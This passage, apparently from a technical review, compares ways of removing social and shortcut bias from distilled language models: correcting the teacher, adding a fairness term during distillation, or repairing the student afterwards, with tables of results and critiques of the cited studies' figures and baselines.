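- **Distillation in stages:** each model taught the next size down, because students learned best from teachers close to their own size.
- **Copied weights:** the student started from the teacher's first few layers.

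The table gives average differences in points. The hard test contains cases where the shortcut fails or, for images, the group on which the model does worst.

| Training | Teacher and student, ordinary test | Teacher and student, hard test | Small model with and without a teacher, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Distillation in stages | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
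| Copied weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

The student scored 7.3 points below its teacher on the hard test, but the same small network trained without a teacher did about as well as the student. A debiased teacher therefore improved the student's ordinary scores slightly and hardly helped it avoid shortcuts. Better data helped most, as swapped text did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

The paper's headline figures are harder to accept. It defines the "spurious gap" as the ordinary score minus the hard score, and reports that the student's gap is 12.7 points wider than the teacher's. The remedies reduce this difference to 8.2, 9.9 and 11.5 points. But a student that loses 5.1 points on the ordinary test and 7.3 on the hard one has a gap only 2.2 points wider than its teacher's. The published figures are close to the sum of the two losses instead of the difference between them, so the hard-test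 scores are a safer guide.

### How far this applies to social bias

The blond-hair task is the closest to social bias. If few men in the training photographs are blond, a model may treat a male face as evidence against blond hair and make more mistakes about blond men. Averaged over the image tasks, most students trained with a teacher did worse on the weakest group than the same networks trained alone, although these averages include a task about birds.

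The shared-words shortcut doesn't involve social groups. It also differs from a stereotype in that every test question has a right answer. A model that predicts "she" after "nurse" may be matching its training text accurately, so making it fairer can make it match that text less closely. The study gives reason to doubt that debiasing survives distillation, but we can't infer from it how much of a gender correction would be lost.

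Ahn and colleagues tested gender bias directly and found that some of the correction survived distillation. The student of a debiased teacher had an average association score of 0.836, compared with 0.992 for plain distillation. The unchanged data term may explain part of the remaining bias.

### Repairing a finished student

*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* starts with a student that someone has already distilled and released, without the original training text. Its loss has three parts:

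loss = change in predictions on stand-in text + β × preference loss + (λ/2) × (distance from the original weights)²

The first and last parts keep the student close to its original state. The middle part uses pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. In one pair, the good answer is "I borrowed money from someone and paid it back", and the bad one ends "and never returned it".

preference loss = −log P(good) − α × log σ(log(odds of good / odds of bad))

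P is the typical probability per token, so the loss doesn't penalise long answers. The odds are P/(1 − P), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the good answer has a probability of 0.2 and the bad one 0.4. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.67, and the logarithm of the ratio is −0.98. With α at 0.1, as in the experiments, the loss is 1.61 + 0.13 = 1.74. The first term makes up most of the loss, and it only rewards raising the probability of the good answer.

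The researchers don't minimise this loss by ordinary training. They approximate the solution with one calculated step:

1. They run 10,000 stand-in examples through the student to estimate which changes to its weights would alter its predictions most.
2. They work out which change would reduce the preference loss fastest.
3. They shrink the parts of that change that would disturb the predictions, and then apply it.

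They repaired three GPT-2 students that had learned to follow instructions from a larger GPT-2, and three Qwen students distilled during general training. Each range below covers three students and two choices of stand-in text.

| Students | Ethics score | Truthfulness score | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 to 760 million parameters | 5.32% to 8.55% better | 1.58% to 4.77% better | 1.56% |
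| Qwen, 200 million to 1.2 billion | 5.26% to 8.48% better | 3.95% to 6.10% better | 0.35% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are logarithms of odds. The smallest GPT-2 student's ethics score went from −3.36 to −3.60, where lower is better. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of a bad answer over a good one, those odds fell by about 21%. The repaired students' truthfulness scores were all above 4.9, which under the same assumption means they still strongly favoured false answers.

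The paper compares each repaired student only with its unrepaired version. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs might have done as well, so the results don't show that the extra constraints are necessary. The paper also gives no scores for the teachers, so readers can't tell whether distillation caused the problems.

Developers could try the same method on stereotypes, but the preference loss always rewards a larger preference for the good answer. That makes sense when the choice is between a true statement and a false one. After "The engineer said that", however, the aim is usually to have no preference between "he" and "she", and a student trained to prefer "she" could end up biased towards "she".

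### Fine-tuning towards a chosen balance

A loss with a definite target avoids this problem. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) fine-tuned several models, including the already distilled DistilBERT, towards either an equal split between men and women in each profession or the real split in US labour statistics.

They measured the model's associations between a profession and 11 pairs of gendered words, then converted them into a male and a female share that add up to 1. The bias for one profession is half the KL divergence from the target:

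bias = ½ × Σ target share × log(target share / model's share)

For example, 8% of US dental assistants are men and 92% are women. If the model's shares are 30% men and 70% women, its bias is 0.073 measured against the real split and 0.044 measured against an equal one.

The table shows the results for DistilBERT, averaged over five random seeds. Language loss measures how badly the model predicts missing words in a set of Wikipedia passages, and was 0.477 before fine-tuning. AttenD is an earlier method that equalises how much attention the network gives to paired words such as "he" and "she".

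| Target | Method | Reduction in bias | Language loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Average over professions | 99.6% | 0.515 |
| Equal | AttenD | 98.9% | 10.8 |
| Real | Average over professions | 63.9% | 0.510 |
| Real | Weighted by type of profession | 66.4% | 0.573 |
| Real | Weighted, plus a language term | 59.8% | 0.510 |

The equal target almost eliminated the measured bias and did little damage to the model's language. For the real target, Shrestha and Srinivasan recommend the last version, which weights male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced professions differently. On DistilBERT, the simple average reduced overall bias slightly more with the same language loss, but reduced it less for female-dominated professions.

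The test used new professions and new sentence templates, so the student hadn't just memorised its training sentences. But the test used the same gendered words as the training, and the bias score is the quantity that the training minimised. A good score therefore doesn't show that the student would write less stereotyped text.

The real target may even strengthen stereotypes. DistilBERT started with a bias of 0.032 measured against an equal split and 0.107 measured against the real one. Moving it towards the real split therefore probably strengthened its associations between gender and jobs, even though the real target counts this as reducing bias. Shrestha and Srinivasan defend the real target for uses such as health advice, where accurate facts about groups matter.

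Measured against the equal target, BERT's bias started at 0.096, three times DistilBERT's. Fine-tuning brought both close to zero, so the student's bias after distillation made little difference to the outcome.

These experiments lack a control in which the student is fine-tuned on similar text with no correction. A fair test would include one, because *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that much of the apparent reduction in bias might come from fine-tuning itself.

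### Side effects on other groups

Correcting one kind of bias can make a model worse on another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train three models on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, then tested them on BBQ's other categories. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers more strongly than it did before. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ambiguous questions.

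| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, new questions | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

The combined scores don't show the losses on ambiguous questions. On physical appearance, Llama's accuracy fell from 58% to 43% on ambiguous questions but rose from 68% to 88% on clear ones, so its overall accuracy improved. The model may have become more likely to name someone. Naming someone is wrong on an ambiguous question, but it isn't always the stereotyped answer, and the study doesn't report BBQ's bias scores. Paraschou and colleagues also acknowledge that training and testing on one benchmark makes it hard to separate learning about fairness from learning the question format.

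Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four methods on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. One method puts instructions in the prompt, one edits some of the model's weights, and two remove a "bias direction" from its internal vectors. Each experiment targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and a combined StereoSet score measured the effect on all four:

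combined score = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases, and it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other biases.

Some of this damage may be a loss of language ability rather than fairness. If s stays at 60 while the language score falls from 90 to 80, the combined score drops from 72 to 64 although the model is no more biased. That loss still matters for distilled students, because Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more language ability. The results also depend on StereoSet, which contains flawed items.

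Neither study compared a fairness term with correction after distillation. A fairness term for gender could have the same side effects on other groups, which is a reason to test those groups whichever method a developer uses.

### Cost, data and later training

| When to correct | Extra cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | Debiasing the large teacher, once for all its students | The teacher's weights and the distillation text |
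| During distillation | Between almost nothing and a second teacher run per passage, for each student | The teacher's probabilities and the distillation text |
| After distillation | A short round of training for each student | The student's weights and a small, specially made dataset |

Debiasing the teacher makes most sense for a developer who plans to distil many students from it. Correcting the student is the only realistic choice for someone who has downloaded a finished model, and it can take very little data. The target-distribution method needs only about 10,000 short sentences, made by combining roughly 146 professions with 22 gendered words and three templates. The repair method worked with all four kinds of stand-in text tested, so not having the original data need not be a serious obstacle.

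Later training could undo a correction made at any of these stages. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of BERT models often amplifies social bias. It proposes debiasing during fine-tuning, for several demographic groups at once.

Kini and colleagues found that the type of later training matters. With neutral instructions, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning gave stereotyped replies 14.40% of the time. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning did so 4.46% of the time, close to the 4.91% of ordinary instruction-tuned models. But when told to be offensive in general, the models fine-tuned on reasoning gave stereotyped replies 6.85% of the time, against 1.82% for the ordinary models. These averages cover different sets of models, and the researchers didn't measure how much of an earlier bias correction survives later training.

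There is little evidence that a correction lasts longer if it comes earlier. The practical advantage of correcting the student is that a developer can do it last, after adapting the model to its final task, and repeat it after any further training.

No published study seems to have compared removing bias before, during and after distillation on the same student model. Ahn and colleagues' blending only narrowly beat a debiased teacher, and Gupta and colleagues' full method nearly tied with fine-tuning after distillation.

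### What distillation studies should report

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticises the assumption that a student with its teacher's main test score has also kept the teacher's other relevant abilities. Wang proposes measuring each important ability on the inputs where it matters:

loss of an ability = average difference between teacher and student on those inputs

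Authors would summarise the results in a "Distillation Loss Statement", which covers eight points:

- what the student is for
- which main score supports the claim of success
- which other abilities matter for that use
- how the authors tried to preserve them
- which difficult cases they tested
- what the student lost, and which possible losses they didn't measure
- which losses are acceptable, and which differences are intended
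- what users should conclude

A fairness-trained student is supposed to differ from its teacher, so it is especially useful to distinguish losses from intended differences. For FairDistillation, closer probabilities for "he" and "she" near "doctor" would be intended, but a weaker preference for "she" after "my sister" would be a harmful loss.

Wang presents an argument and a checklist of 50 papers, but no experiment showing that such statements improve research. The proposed statement also compares the student only with its teacher, so a study of a fairness term would still need the plainly distilled student and the student corrected after distillation as baselines.
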